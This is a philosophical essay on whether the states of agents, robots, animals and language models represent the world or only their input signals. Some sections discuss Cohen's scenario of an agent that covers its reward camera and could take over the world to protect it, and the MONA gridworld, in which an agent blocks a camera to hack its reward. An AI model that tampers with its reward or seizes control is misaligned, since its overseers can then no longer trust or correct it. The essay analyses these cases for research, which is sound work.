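The second assumption does more work than it may seem to. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left, gives the proximal model a 10% chance, and would lose 1 unit of reward by trying the paper. If the proximal model is right, leaving the paper in place gains 0.6 on each of the remaining 99 steps, or 59.4 in total. A 10% chance of that is worth about 5.9, so the experiment is a good bet. With only five steps left, it is worth just 0.24 and the agent shouldn't bother. (This ignores the possibility that somebody removes the paper.)

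Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a simulated game, so the agent would have no reason to test the more complex one. An interviewer suggests showing the agent some pieces of paper in training and marking the resulting rewards as wrong. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has marked it as wrong. He is open to the idea that enough steps like this might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

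His fifth assumption is that the agent could take over the world to protect its control of the camera. That ability would make the agent much more dangerous, but it would not affect which model the agent believes.

The argument is a prediction about what an agent would learn, based on the assumption that the agent can represent boxes, cameras and paper. An agent that plans to cover its camera must represent the camera as an object in a room, with a line of sight that paper can block. Cohen even imagines the agent worrying about comets. If it adopts the proximal model, its goal concerns its own input, but many of its other states concern the world. So tampering with a reward channel would not be evidence that an agent represents only signals, and a plan to tamper would, if anything, be evidence that it represents more.

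The argument also doesn't show that an agent's goal concerned the signal before the experiment. The training data fitted both models, so training history doesn't settle whether the goal concerned the world or the signal, much as it didn't when a state that tracked only a signal would have earned the same reinforcement. Once the agent has covered the camera and learned from the result, its training history supports the view that its goal concerns the signal. On the deployment view, however, people sent the reward to convey how good the world was, so an agent that takes it to be about the camera has misunderstood it.

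### Does the agent represent its reward at all?

Cohen's agent receives its rewards as data and reasons about where they come from, but many trained networks do not. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent but does not thereby become its goal. His argument concerns model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts how likely a system is to take each action without teaching it a model of its surroundings.

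A one-weight network shows how such training works. Suppose that in front of a wall the robot rolls forwards with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

where w is the weight. At w = 0, p is 0.5. If the robot rolls forwards and then gets a reward R, a simple version of the update adds R·(1 − p) to w. A reward of 1 raises w to 0.5 and p to about 0.62, while a reward of 2 raises w to 1 and p to about 0.73. In both cases the reward arrives after the action and only determines how much the weight changes. While the robot was choosing, nothing inside it varied with the reward it was about to get.

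Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* (2026), makes a similar point about networks that process each input in a single pass. The reward arrives after the network has processed the input, so it changes the weights but not that processing. It would therefore be odd to say that the network used the reward to evaluate the input.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two things that people call a goal: the success metric that training uses to change the agent, and the target state that the trained agent acts to bring about. People keep learning while they pursue target states, but an agent whose training has stopped only pursues them. Reward could be the robot's success metric while its target state is being near a wall. When Butlin ties an agent's goals to greater reward, he is likewise describing a standard by which its actions succeed or fail, and doesn't mean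 that the agent has reward in mind.

Turner's argument has two limits. First, some agents may represent reward. DQN outputs estimates of future reward, so training gave it states that plausibly have the function of tracking reward. A network trained by algorithm distillation, which Butlin also discusses, may well represent reward too, because it can connect rewards with earlier observations and actions, and this affects what it does next. Second, even where Turner is right, he has ruled out only reward as the proximal content. The one-weight robot doesn't represent its reward, but its response to the wall could still be a response to a sensor reading.

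Behaviour may also fail to show whether an agent's goals are about the world or the signal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. In his example, it would choose to get the reward for eating pizza without eating any. He notes that an agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

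### When the score and the task come apart

An experiment in *MONA* (2025) separates what the designers want from what they measure. An agent moves on a small grid, usually four cells by four, and can push boxes into a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the agent receives a reward of 1 for each box. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing every box into the hole.

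The designers also keep a score that the agent never sees. It gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. With three boxes, an agent that behaves as intended gets a reward of 1 and a hidden score of 1. An agent that blocks the camera and uses all three boxes gets a reward of 3 but a hidden score of −1.

*MONA* proposes a way to train agents to avoid such tricks. The agent learns to maximise only short-term results, including approval of each action from an overseer who considers the longer-term consequences. For this grid, the researchers simulated the overseer by calculating the best strategy for the hidden score. They report that the method can reduce multi-step reward hacking, which makes sense because blocking the camera increases the reward only later. By Butlin's criteria, much of the foresight then belongs to the overseer. He says something similar about a network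 trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner. The copied actions have instrumental value, but the copying process isn't sensitive to it.

The experiment doesn't show that an agent that blocks the camera only ever had the signal as its goal. Both scores count boxes in a hole, so an agent with a goal about boxes could behave the same way if it wanted more boxes in the hole than the designers do. There is a camera, as in Cohen's example, but this one ends the episode and doesn't deliver the reward. To tell a goal about boxes from a goal about the signal, an experiment would have to let the agent collect reward with no box in the hole, or fill the hole without collecting any reward.

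The experiment brings out a disagreement about what counts as a mistake. Pushing in a second box is a failure if the designers' purposes fix the agent's task, but a success if its training history does, because training rewarded it. On both views, though, the task concerns boxes. The boxes are simulated, and if the agent's input is a complete list of what is in each cell, there may be little difference between representing the grid and representing the input.

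Asking which thing an agent evaluates may be more useful than asking whether it values "the world" or "the signal". In his work on what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad, Butlin suggests that what a state evaluates depends on the behaviour it motivates. A bad feeling about touching a bruise makes you stop the action, a good feeling about a beautiful view makes you seek that state again, and fear of a rearing cobra makes you withdraw from the snake. On this view, a negative state that made the robot back away from a wall might evaluate the wall. If the state only made the robot less likely to repeat its last turn of the wheels, it would evaluate the turn, which is the robot's own output.

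## The view that internal processing can reach past the sensors

Purposes, training and reward bear on what a state is for. Some philosophers think content also depends on the processing between the sensors and the state. If many different signals lead to the same internal state and seem to share only their source, the state seems to be about that source.

### One worm, many retinal images

An object of height h at distance D spans an angle of 2·arctan(h/2D) at the eye, so a worm's image grows as the worm gets closer. Toads can allow for this, an ability psychologists call size constancy. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar quotes Peter Schulte's example of an elongated object 1 cm high. The toad's T5(2) cells normally fire both when the object is far away and its image is 2° high, and when it is close and its image is 32° high. By the formula, these distances are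 about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. A speck 0.6 mm high would also make a 2° image from 1.7 cm, so image size alone doesn't distinguish a distant worm from a nearby speck.

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argues that constancies distinguish perception of the world from mere sensory registration. Roughly, a state registers a condition if it reliably varies with that condition and the organism benefits from this. The magnets in Dretske's bacterium register a magnetic field. A biologist can explain the bacterium's behavior by citing the correlation and its usefulness, and calling the magnets accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation. The toad needs a different explanation, because its cells respond in the same way to very different stimulation. Psychologists describe how its visual system estimates an object's size from image size and distance cues, and an estimate can be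 right or wrong. Burge attributes perception where scientists need explanations of this kind.

Burge rejects teleosemantics. He argues that biological functions concern what helps an organism survive and reproduce, and a state can do that without being accurate. Schulte (2015) replies in *Perceptual representations* that one can combine some of Burge's insights with a teleosemantic theory.

Constancy may be too common to mark the boundary by itself. *The role of sensory adaptation in the retina* describes a constancy that arises inside the insect eye, where adaptation keeps the response to patterns of reflectance nearly the same across a wide range of light levels. This is a by-product of making the receptors and neurones work accurately. A defender of Burge could reply that it doesn't count, because a receptor that adjusts its sensitivity isn't estimating anything. But that reply makes estimation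 the mark of perception, and an unchanging response to changing signals only a sign of it.

### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses constancies to repair Neander's theory that a perceptual state represents whatever the mechanism producing it has the function of responding to. Besides the asymmetry of means and ends, Neander appeals to an asymmetry in information. A worm-shaped retinal image carries information about the worm but not vice versa, and she takes this as a reason to think that the perceptual state represents the worm rather than the image.

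Schulte thinks Neander's rule can assign content that is too distal. Suppose an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at the red ones because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so the rule allows the toad's perceptual state to represent it. But Neander wants perceptual states to represent surface properties, not hidden ones.

His own argument starts from the episodes in which the mechanism's responses helped to get it selected:

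1. A perceptual state represents its normal cause, which is the kind of cause that set it off in those episodes.
2. A condition is a normal cause only if it was present in all of them.
3. Since toads have size constancy, no single type of retinal pattern was present in all of them.
4. A small elongated object moving lengthwise was present in all of them.
5. So the state represents the object and not a retinal pattern.

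An opponent can avoid the conclusion by joining retinal patterns into a disjunction ("an image of 2°, or of 5°, or of 32°", and so on) long enough that one of them was present every time. Schulte therefore adds a naturalness condition, on which the content is the most natural normal cause, with "most natural" meaning "least disjunctive". The potassium example also calls for an immediacy condition. Because redness and richness in potassium are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate cause, redness.

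### Garson's objections and Schulte's answer

Garson thinks Dretske had a better solution in 1986. Suppose a snake can trigger an animal's internal state R by either its look or its rattle. R is no more about the look than about the rattle, so the snake is the only non-arbitrary candidate for what R represents. This argument requires only that several kinds of signal lead to one state. Constancy mechanisms are a special case, since in the standard examples all the signals belong to one sense. The earlier robot whose flag went up for either a strong reflection or a short echo also meets the requirement, though it has no constancy of that kind.

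Garson objects that Schulte's argument for the narrow requirement supports only the broad one. It is like arguing that knowledge requires *justified* true belief because nobody can know what is false or what they don't believe. Schulte could answer that his theory covers only sensory perception and need not be more general. Garson anticipates this reply and suspects that he and Schulte may disagree about how much generality matters in a philosophical theory.

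He also objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to correct the wrong answer that the theory gives without it. Dretske dealt with long disjunctions by appealing to learning. A kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to detect them by smell as well. The list of signals that set off R can therefore keep growing, so no fixed list can be R's content throughout the rat's life. Garson goes further and denies that any such list is R's content at any point, because the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signals the rat happens to learn to use.

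Finally, he objects that the potassium case belongs to the vertical dispute and isn't a distality problem, because redness and richness in potassium are both properties of the insect. He is right, but a complete theory of content would still have to say which property the toad represents.

In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable. He raises two problems for it. The empirical problem, on a natural reading, is that many perceptual states may have no means of acquiring new triggers. If the toad's T5(2) cells can't learn a new sign of worms, Dretske's solution gives them no distal content, although toads were the standard example. The problem of changing response functions is that learning can change what a mechanism has the function of responding to. Once the rat has learned the smell, its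 mechanism may have a new function, to respond to the look, the rattle or the smell. There would then be a correct list of these signs for each stage of the rat's life.

Even if the rat's mechanism has the same open-ended function throughout, as Garson could insist, that function can be described as a rule about signals, without mentioning snakes. The mechanism recruits signals that regularly accompany the ones that already trigger R. Garson seems right that constancy mechanisms are one case of something broader, and Schulte seems right that requiring learning is too demanding, but neither has shown that the snake is the only thing the signals have in common.

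### A robot that divides

The one-sensor robot stopped too close to dark walls because its reading depended on reflectance as well as distance. Give it a second sensor that measures the wall's reflectance and returns r. The robot can now work out the distance by rearranging the formula for s:

d = 100·√(r/s)

It raises its flag and stops when d falls to 10. Each row below gives the two readings at that moment.

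| Wall | r | s | s/r | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 cm |
| Reflectance 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 10 cm |
| Reflectance 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 | 100 | 10 cm |
| White, second sensor stuck at 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | about 14.1 cm |

A defender of distal content will point to the top three rows, where the distance is the same but each sensor's reading varies. If content is whatever the cases have in common, the flag represents the distance.

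The critic points to the fourth column. The pairs (1, 100), (0.5, 50) and (0.25, 25) share a property at the sensors, since s/r is 100 in each. One short equation covers every pair, so the property is not really a disjunction. The property is also present in the bottom row, where the flag goes up even though the wall is more than 4 cm too far away.

Balthazar raises the same difficulty for colour constancy. Under light of intensity 6, a white surface with reflectance 1 and a grey one with reflectance 0.5 send light of intensity 6 and 3 to the eye. If the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A visual system that treats the brightest region in view as white will identify the white surface correctly both times. But it does so by responding to a property of the incoming light, being the brightest region, that stayed the same when the light dimmed. Balthazar calls this the Proximal Surrogate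 Strategy. If the light is uneven, with 3 falling on the white surface and 9 on the grey, the eye receives 3 and 4.5, and the system mistakes the grey surface for the white one because the grey surface is now the brightest region. Balthazar's mechanism is deliberately simple, but more realistic models of colour constancy also work from features of the incoming signal.

Neander's test of what a mechanism responds to further weakens the defender's case. She holds that a toad's cells respond to a worm because it is small, elongated and moving lengthwise, not because it is food, since cardboard with those features would also set them off and food of another shape wouldn't. The robot's flag goes up when the ratio is 100 even if the wall is 14.1 cm away, and it stays down when the wall is 10 cm away but a faulty sensor changes the ratio. By the same test, then, the robot responds to the ratio rather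 than the distance. The defender can exclude faulty sensors as abnormal, but when the sensors work, the ratio and the distance always vary together, so the test no longer supports either answer.

The naturalness condition might still help. Balthazar mentions that philosophers treat distances in space and time as standard examples of perfectly natural relations, and a ratio between the outputs of two manufactured sensors is hardly as natural. The defender has a better case here than with colour. A surface absorbs light because of gaps between the energies available to its electrons, and Balthazar argues that these gaps are relations between energies, much like the relations between regions of the incoming light.

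But Schulte defines the most natural candidate as the least disjunctive one, and "s/r is 100" is no more disjunctive than "the wall is 10 cm away". If the two tie, his immediacy condition implies that the content is the more immediate cause, which is the ratio. He added that condition to keep content from being too distal, but in this case it would limit content to what happens at the sensors.

Disjunctiveness also depends on how the sensors encode things. Suppose the reflectance sensor returned the letter A for a white wall, B for a reflectance of 0.5 and C for 0.25, and the robot looked up the right value of s in a table. The signals' only common description would be a list, "A with 100, or B with 50, or C with 25", and Schulte's theory would favour the distance. Replacing the letters with numbers would make the ratio a candidate again, though the robot would stop in the same places. Few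 people would expect the sensor's format to determine whether a robot's state is about a wall.

The defender has shown that the flag doesn't represent either reading alone, which is progress over the one-sensor robot. But the flag could still represent a combination of readings, as the critic has shown, and some combination will always be a candidate because the wall can affect the flag only through the readings. A constancy mechanism reduces the many signals that a distance can produce to one complicated condition on those signals, and something else has to rule out that condition as what the flag represents.

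### Stopping when s/r reaches 100

Suppose again that designers could write either of two specifications for the robot. If they write "stop 10 cm from the wall", they have it divide by r so that it stops at the right distance. The ratio is then a means to that end, and a stop at 14.1 cm is a failure. This answers the ratio objection without appealing to naturalness, but the answer depends on the robot's function. The division explains only how the robot performs that function in front of so many different walls.

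If the specification is "stop when s/r reaches 100", the robot can have the same parts, code and constancy mechanism, but stopping at 14.1 cm is now a success. Schulte's theory gives no reason to say otherwise, because its added conditions select among things that a mechanism already has the function of responding to. If the specification is the only source of functions, the ratio is the only candidate. So on a theory like his, a constancy mechanism can't confer distal content unless it also has the function of tracking distance.

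Constancy alone, without the link to functions, would not explain why a stop at 14.1 cm is a mistake when the ratio was exactly what the robot computed, even though it would make the flag about distance under either specification. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, begin from the point that one response can equally be a response to several things, whereas recognising something is an achievement that can fail. Information alone doesn't supply a standard for mistakes either. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent theories that rely only on information attribute content at the wrong distance, and the inequality from the near-far robot supports the same conclusion.

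It is hard, though, to imagine why anyone would write "stop when s/r reaches 100" without caring about distance. When both sensors work,

s/r = 10,000/d²

and the reflectance has cancelled out. An engineer who divides by r has taken trouble to remove the one thing besides distance that affects the reading. That is strong evidence of a purpose that concerns distance, and so a good reason to doubt premise 3 of the argument from the specification, that the designers gave the robot only the task they wrote down. It isn't conclusive, since the engineer might only want to test a circuit.

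A constancy mechanism that emerges in training is also evidence of what training selected for. If a network learns to correct for reflectance because failing to do so made it stop too late in front of dark walls, the mechanism suggests that training selected for networks that track distance, provided the training targets were correct.

Balthazar shows how much the history matters by imagining an animal whose visual system is capable of constancy but whose ancestors always lived in unvarying light. The same type of signal preceded the state in every episode that selection acted on, so the unused capacity doesn't rule out that signal as the content. A network trained only among white walls would be in the same position. Even if its weights happened to divide by r, r would have been 1 throughout training, and every correct stop would have come with a reading of 100. If engineers then tested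 the network on dark walls and it performed perfectly, on Schulte's theory that still wouldn't settle that its state was about distance.

### Estimating position with a Kalman filter

Robots in use today often combine several imperfect sensors by a method that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of something, such as the distance to a wall, along with a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. It alternates between two steps. It predicts how the distance has changed from what the robot has just done, which adds uncertainty. Then it corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

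new estimate = prediction + K·(measurement − prediction)

K = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

If the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is good, K is close to 1 and the filter relies mostly on the measurement. If the sensor is poor, K is close to 0 and the filter mostly keeps its prediction. Each correction multiplies the variance by (1 − K).

Suppose the robot's last estimate was 20 cm with a variance of 3. Its wheel readings show that it has rolled forwards 5 cm, and since wheels slip, the filter adds 1 to the variance. The prediction is 15 cm with a variance of 4. The light and reflectance sensors together give 13 cm, also with a variance of 4, so K is 0.5 and the estimate moves to 14 cm with a variance of 2. An echo sensor then gives 15.5 cm with a variance of 1. K is now 2/3, and the estimate moves to 15 cm with a variance of about 0.67,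 which is lower than that of any measurement that went into it.

This looks like a much better case for distal content than a single division. The estimate draws on light, sound and the robot's own movement, and it stays roughly right when any one of them is a little off. Dretske's broad requirement is easily met. Yet the ratio objection carries over. Putting the two corrections together gives

estimate = prediction/6 + light measurement/6 + 2·(echo measurement)/3

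so the internal state that stands for 15 cm always follows signals for which this sum is 15. With the same prediction, measurements of 19 cm and 14 cm would produce it just as well as 13 cm and 15.5 cm. A weighted sum is no more disjunctive than a ratio. More sensors make the estimate better without removing the proximal candidate.

The standard by which engineers design the filter usually favours the view that its estimate represents the distance. In the textbook derivation, Kalman's formula for K minimises the expected squared difference between the estimate and the true distance. This standard refers to the world beyond the sensors, since the true distance isn't among the robot's inputs. A filter built to meet it fails at its task when it misplaces a wall, even if it combined its readings flawlessly.

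Engineers can also tune a filter by how well it predicts its next measurements, which they can check from the robot's own records without measuring the actual distance to a wall. But a filter can predict well and still get the distance wrong. Suppose someone calibrates the light sensors, the echo sensor and the wheels with a misprinted ruler whose 10 cm mark is really at 9.5 cm. The measurements will all agree with one another, and the filter will predict them as well as ever, but its distance estimates will all be wrong. When it estimates 10 cm, the wall will be 9.5 cm away.

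One could reply that the filter represents the distance correctly in units of 0.95 cm. The task of predicting measurements neither rules this out nor requires it. The task leaves even more open if a program learns the whole filter from recorded signals. If such a filter keeps two numbers, they might be distance and speed, or two different mixtures of distance and speed. In a linear filter, either pair predicts the same signals equally well, given matching changes elsewhere in the filter. An engineer who wants one of the numbers to be a distance in centimetres has to measure some real distances and fit a conversion to them, which gives the filter a task that concerns walls.

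## Text-only language models and the view that an inner model gives distal content

A text-only language model is the extreme case of a system with a sensor-level specification. It takes in tokens, puts out tokens, and learns by comparing its predictions with more tokens. A robot's filter receives light reflected from a wall, but the world affects the language model only through what people write. Even so, researchers can fit a conversion from the model's activations to latitude and longitude, much as an engineer fits one from the numbers in a filter to centimetres. Some of them take this as evidence that the language model contains a model of the world, which would make its states about places as well as words.

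### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

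The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similar messages that way. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

Bender and Koller's argument rests on their definition of meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to communicate, which is always about something outside language. Understanding e means recovering i. The octopus receives only expressions, and they argue that no quantity of these reveals what speakers use them to communicate. Similarly, a model trained on Java code with no record of what the programs do cannot learn to run them. They concede that some Java code consists of unit tests, which state what a program should return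 for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these would have partial grounding.

The bear example is the weaker part of Bender and Koller's argument. They sent a similar plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got a useless reply. But people have written a lot about fighting off animals, and a model trained on enough of that writing could give good advice. Good advice wouldn't show that the model understood it, so the example can't settle whether a model understands what it writes.

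It's harder to dismiss the point that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut placed in front of it. But being unable to recognise something is different from having no states about it. Studies have found that people blind from birth have a good grasp of which colours are similar, although they can't pick out a red object by looking. Bender and Koller could reply that blind people share a world with those who teach them colour words, and the octopus doesn't.

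Their conclusion is also about understanding a language, which they define as recovering what a speaker intends. Many philosophers think a frog has states about flies, even though it can't recover what a speaker intends. So the octopus could fail to understand every message and still have states about A's island.

Williams points out that the thought experiment is most persuasive if a state can be about something only through causal or informational links. The octopus has indirect links to coconuts, through A's messages. But Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is one reason to look for content in the structure of the octopus's states instead.

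### An octopus with a map

Suppose a straight path on A's island runs from her hut to a spring and on to a cave. She writes that the walk from the hut to the spring takes 10 minutes and the walk from the spring to the cave takes 15. The octopus keeps the numbers 0, 10 and 25 to predict what she will write next. The difference between any two numbers is the walking time between the corresponding places.

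This is a structural correspondence. In its simplest form, it is a mapping f from internal states to outside things such that an internal relation R holds between states a and b exactly when an outside relation S holds between f(a) and f(b). The two relations needn't be alike, since here R is a difference between numbers and S is a walk.

Such correspondences are too easy to find. Three unequal voltages inside a toaster, ranked from lowest to highest, can be paired with the hut, the spring and the cave, in their order along the path. They can be paired in the same way with the three planets nearest the Sun. If a structural correspondence were enough for content, the toaster would represent the path, the planets and every other ordered set of three things. So someone who rejects premise 1 of the argument from the specification, that distal content requires a function concerning the world,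 can't rely on the mapping alone.

Defenders of structural accounts usually add that the system must exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success. Williams, who draws on Shea's separate account of map-like representations, divides this into two requirements:

- Causal sensitivity: later processing must respond to the internal relation. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and those differences might match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.
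- Success relevance: how well the system does its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the outside one. Relations among a frog's neurons might match distances among asteroids, but the frog catches no more flies as a result.

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are the standard example that meets both requirements. Each cell fires most when the rat is in a particular familiar place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other. On several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the rat stays still, and use the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The planning responds to the connections, and the route works only if they match which places are actually next to each other. If a strong connection joined the cells for two spots on opposite sides of a wall, the rat might plan a route through the wall.

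The octopus's numbers also seem to pass. It subtracts them to make its predictions, and if 25 drifted to 30, it would expect A to write that the cave is 20 minutes from the spring. But the numbers match both the layout of the island and the times in A's messages. We can't decide which correspondence the octopus exploits without knowing what counts as success.

### Reading colours and places out of activations

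The evidence from real language models is ambiguous in the same way. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared three models with human colour perception. They located 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They asked whether terms with similar activations in a model were also close together in CIELAB.

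They scored the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For BERT, one of the three models, the best layer scored 0.26 when the terms appeared in randomly chosen sentences, so the two rankings agreed on about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The match was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours.

However, they also tested fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. It scored 0.23, only slightly below BERT's best score of 0.24 in a set of matched sentences. RoBERTa reached 0.33 on the bare terms, and all three larger models did better than fastText on a second test, so they do add something. But a good part of the colour structure is already in simple facts about which words occur together. Terms that often appear in fixed phrases such as "Red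 Army" matched colour perception less well, as one would expect if the match came from how people use the words.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something closer to a map. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the activations. They fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude from weighted sums of the activations. On places not used to fit it, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.911, accounting for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates. A similar probe for the years in which historical figures died reached 0.835.

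A probe can supply some of the geography itself. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might merely have a separate feature for each country. The probe could then learn from its training examples where France is and put every French town in the middle of France, even though the model had no map.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each town, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to the town's true location than it put the town itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a town's country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, and add that the features could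 still form a hierarchy of regions.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the Llama-2 results but weakened the case for a map. Barenholtz ran the same analysis on fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name, so no network processed the names. The word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2, and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

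Llama-2's lead was mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or a century, every method ordered places and people poorly. One would expect this if the probes rely on vocabulary, because towns in one country share a language, institutions and weather. Part of the lead also came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tested fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish two towns with the same name. These vectors matched the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death and an older model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates.

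These results show that a successful probe is poor evidence that Llama-2 has a map, but not that it lacks one. Gurnee and Tegmark partly anticipated this when they warned that a model might not use what a probe can find.

### Why months form a circle

In many language models, the activations for the twelve months form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to the fact that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

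The simple models they analyse learn from a score for each pair of words, approximately

log(P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j)))

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together. The score is positive when they do so more often than chance. The model chooses vectors whose products reproduce the scores as well as possible.

A made-up example with four seasons shows how this produces a circle. Let each season score 1 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.6 with the opposite season. Apart from a component that all four share, the following vectors reproduce the scores exactly:

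| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (0.89, 0) |
| Spring | (0, 0.89) |
| Summer | (−0.89, 0) |
| Autumn | (0, −0.89) |

Multiplying winter's coordinates by summer's and adding the products gives about −0.8, and the shared component adds 0.2, for a total of −0.6. The four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only how often words occur together. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They derive similar results for the curve that historical years form and for the ability of a linear probe to read off coordinates, and their predictions fit large language models well.

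So far this favours the view that the states mirror text. But when the researchers deleted every sentence that named two months, the circle survived in models with a moderate number of dimensions. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often people use many other words. If "snow" appears more often with January and "harvest" with September, these associations help keep each month in its place on the circle, even when no sentence mentions both months.

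The circle therefore depends on more than how often months occur together. It also depends on a wider pattern that exists because the world has seasons. This isn't enough to make the states about seasons, because a common cause counts as the content only if the system's success depends on it in the right way, as Shea's example of the frog and its pitcher plants illustrates.

### Changing a state to see what happens

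Intervening on activations can at least show that a model uses them. The clearest experiments are on Othello-GPT, the network trained on transcripts of Othello games. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, with no information about the rules or which squares were adjacent. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%.

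They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on the same layer of a network with random weights. Linear probes did badly, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a closely related representation of the board that is linear. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the investigation to several other language models with new probing methods.

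Next, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses these states, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They scored its predictions by counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included.

| Altered board | Errors without the intervention | Errors with it |
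|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

This is strong evidence of causal sensitivity. The unreachable boards don't settle whether the states are about a board or about the moves. Although no legal list of moves leads to such a board, whether a given square is black is itself a complicated property of the list of moves. The intervention could therefore have combined properties that lists of moves have separately but never together, much as "a square circle" combines two ordinary words.

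It is also somewhat unclear what board the states would be about. The best evidence for an inner board comes from random games generated by a program, in which nobody placed any discs. The evidence is weaker for the network that Li and colleagues trained on games between real players, which made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time and for which the probe was wrong at least 9.4% of the time.

Interventions on language models are less precise. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2 whose activity tracked when songs, films and books came out. They gave the model a work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted, though they report it for only three works.

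Williams describes a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models they studied add a particular vector to the activations, which turns a state that would lead to "Poland" into one that leads to "Warsaw". With made-up coordinates, if France is at (3, 1) and Paris at (3, 4), the step from country to capital is (0, 3). Adding that step to Poland at (5, 2) gives (5, 5), which would be close to Warsaw. When the researchers added the vector they had found to the state for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Where it worked, the relation between two states affected the answer, which is the kind of sensitivity a structural account requires.

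### What success means for a system that only handles text

None of these experiments shows which correspondence the model exploits. Williams considers a model whose internal states correspond to some structure S in the world, such as the relations among colours. The structure of people's use of colour words, T, also corresponds to S. The model might be exploiting its correspondence with T, in which case its correspondence with S is a side effect.

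Whether a system exploits a correspondence depends on whether the correspondence explains its success, and what counts as success depends on the task. A text-only model seems to have only textual tasks, so the octopus argument applies again in a new form. Williams identifies a model's task from its training history, and agrees with the vector grounding argument that training on people's judgements can give a model the task of producing true answers. But a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of producing probable text, so it might seem that T is always the structure that matters for such a model.

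Williams thinks this doesn't follow, because a model could use facts about the world to predict text. For example, if a prompt suggests that the writer is bad at geography, the model might start from a state that matches the real relations between countries and capitals, then adjust its answer away from the truth because such a writer would probably get it wrong. The model's task is purely textual, but that state would have the function of matching the world. But a model could instead work directly from the statistics of which city names follow which country names.

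He proposes an experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers would alter the activations at some layer in two ways, once to match the real capitals more closely and once to match the statistics of city names more closely, and see which change improved the model's predictions more. This works only if the capitals and the statistics differ in some cases. He suggests that they do, since text may link Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with their capitals.

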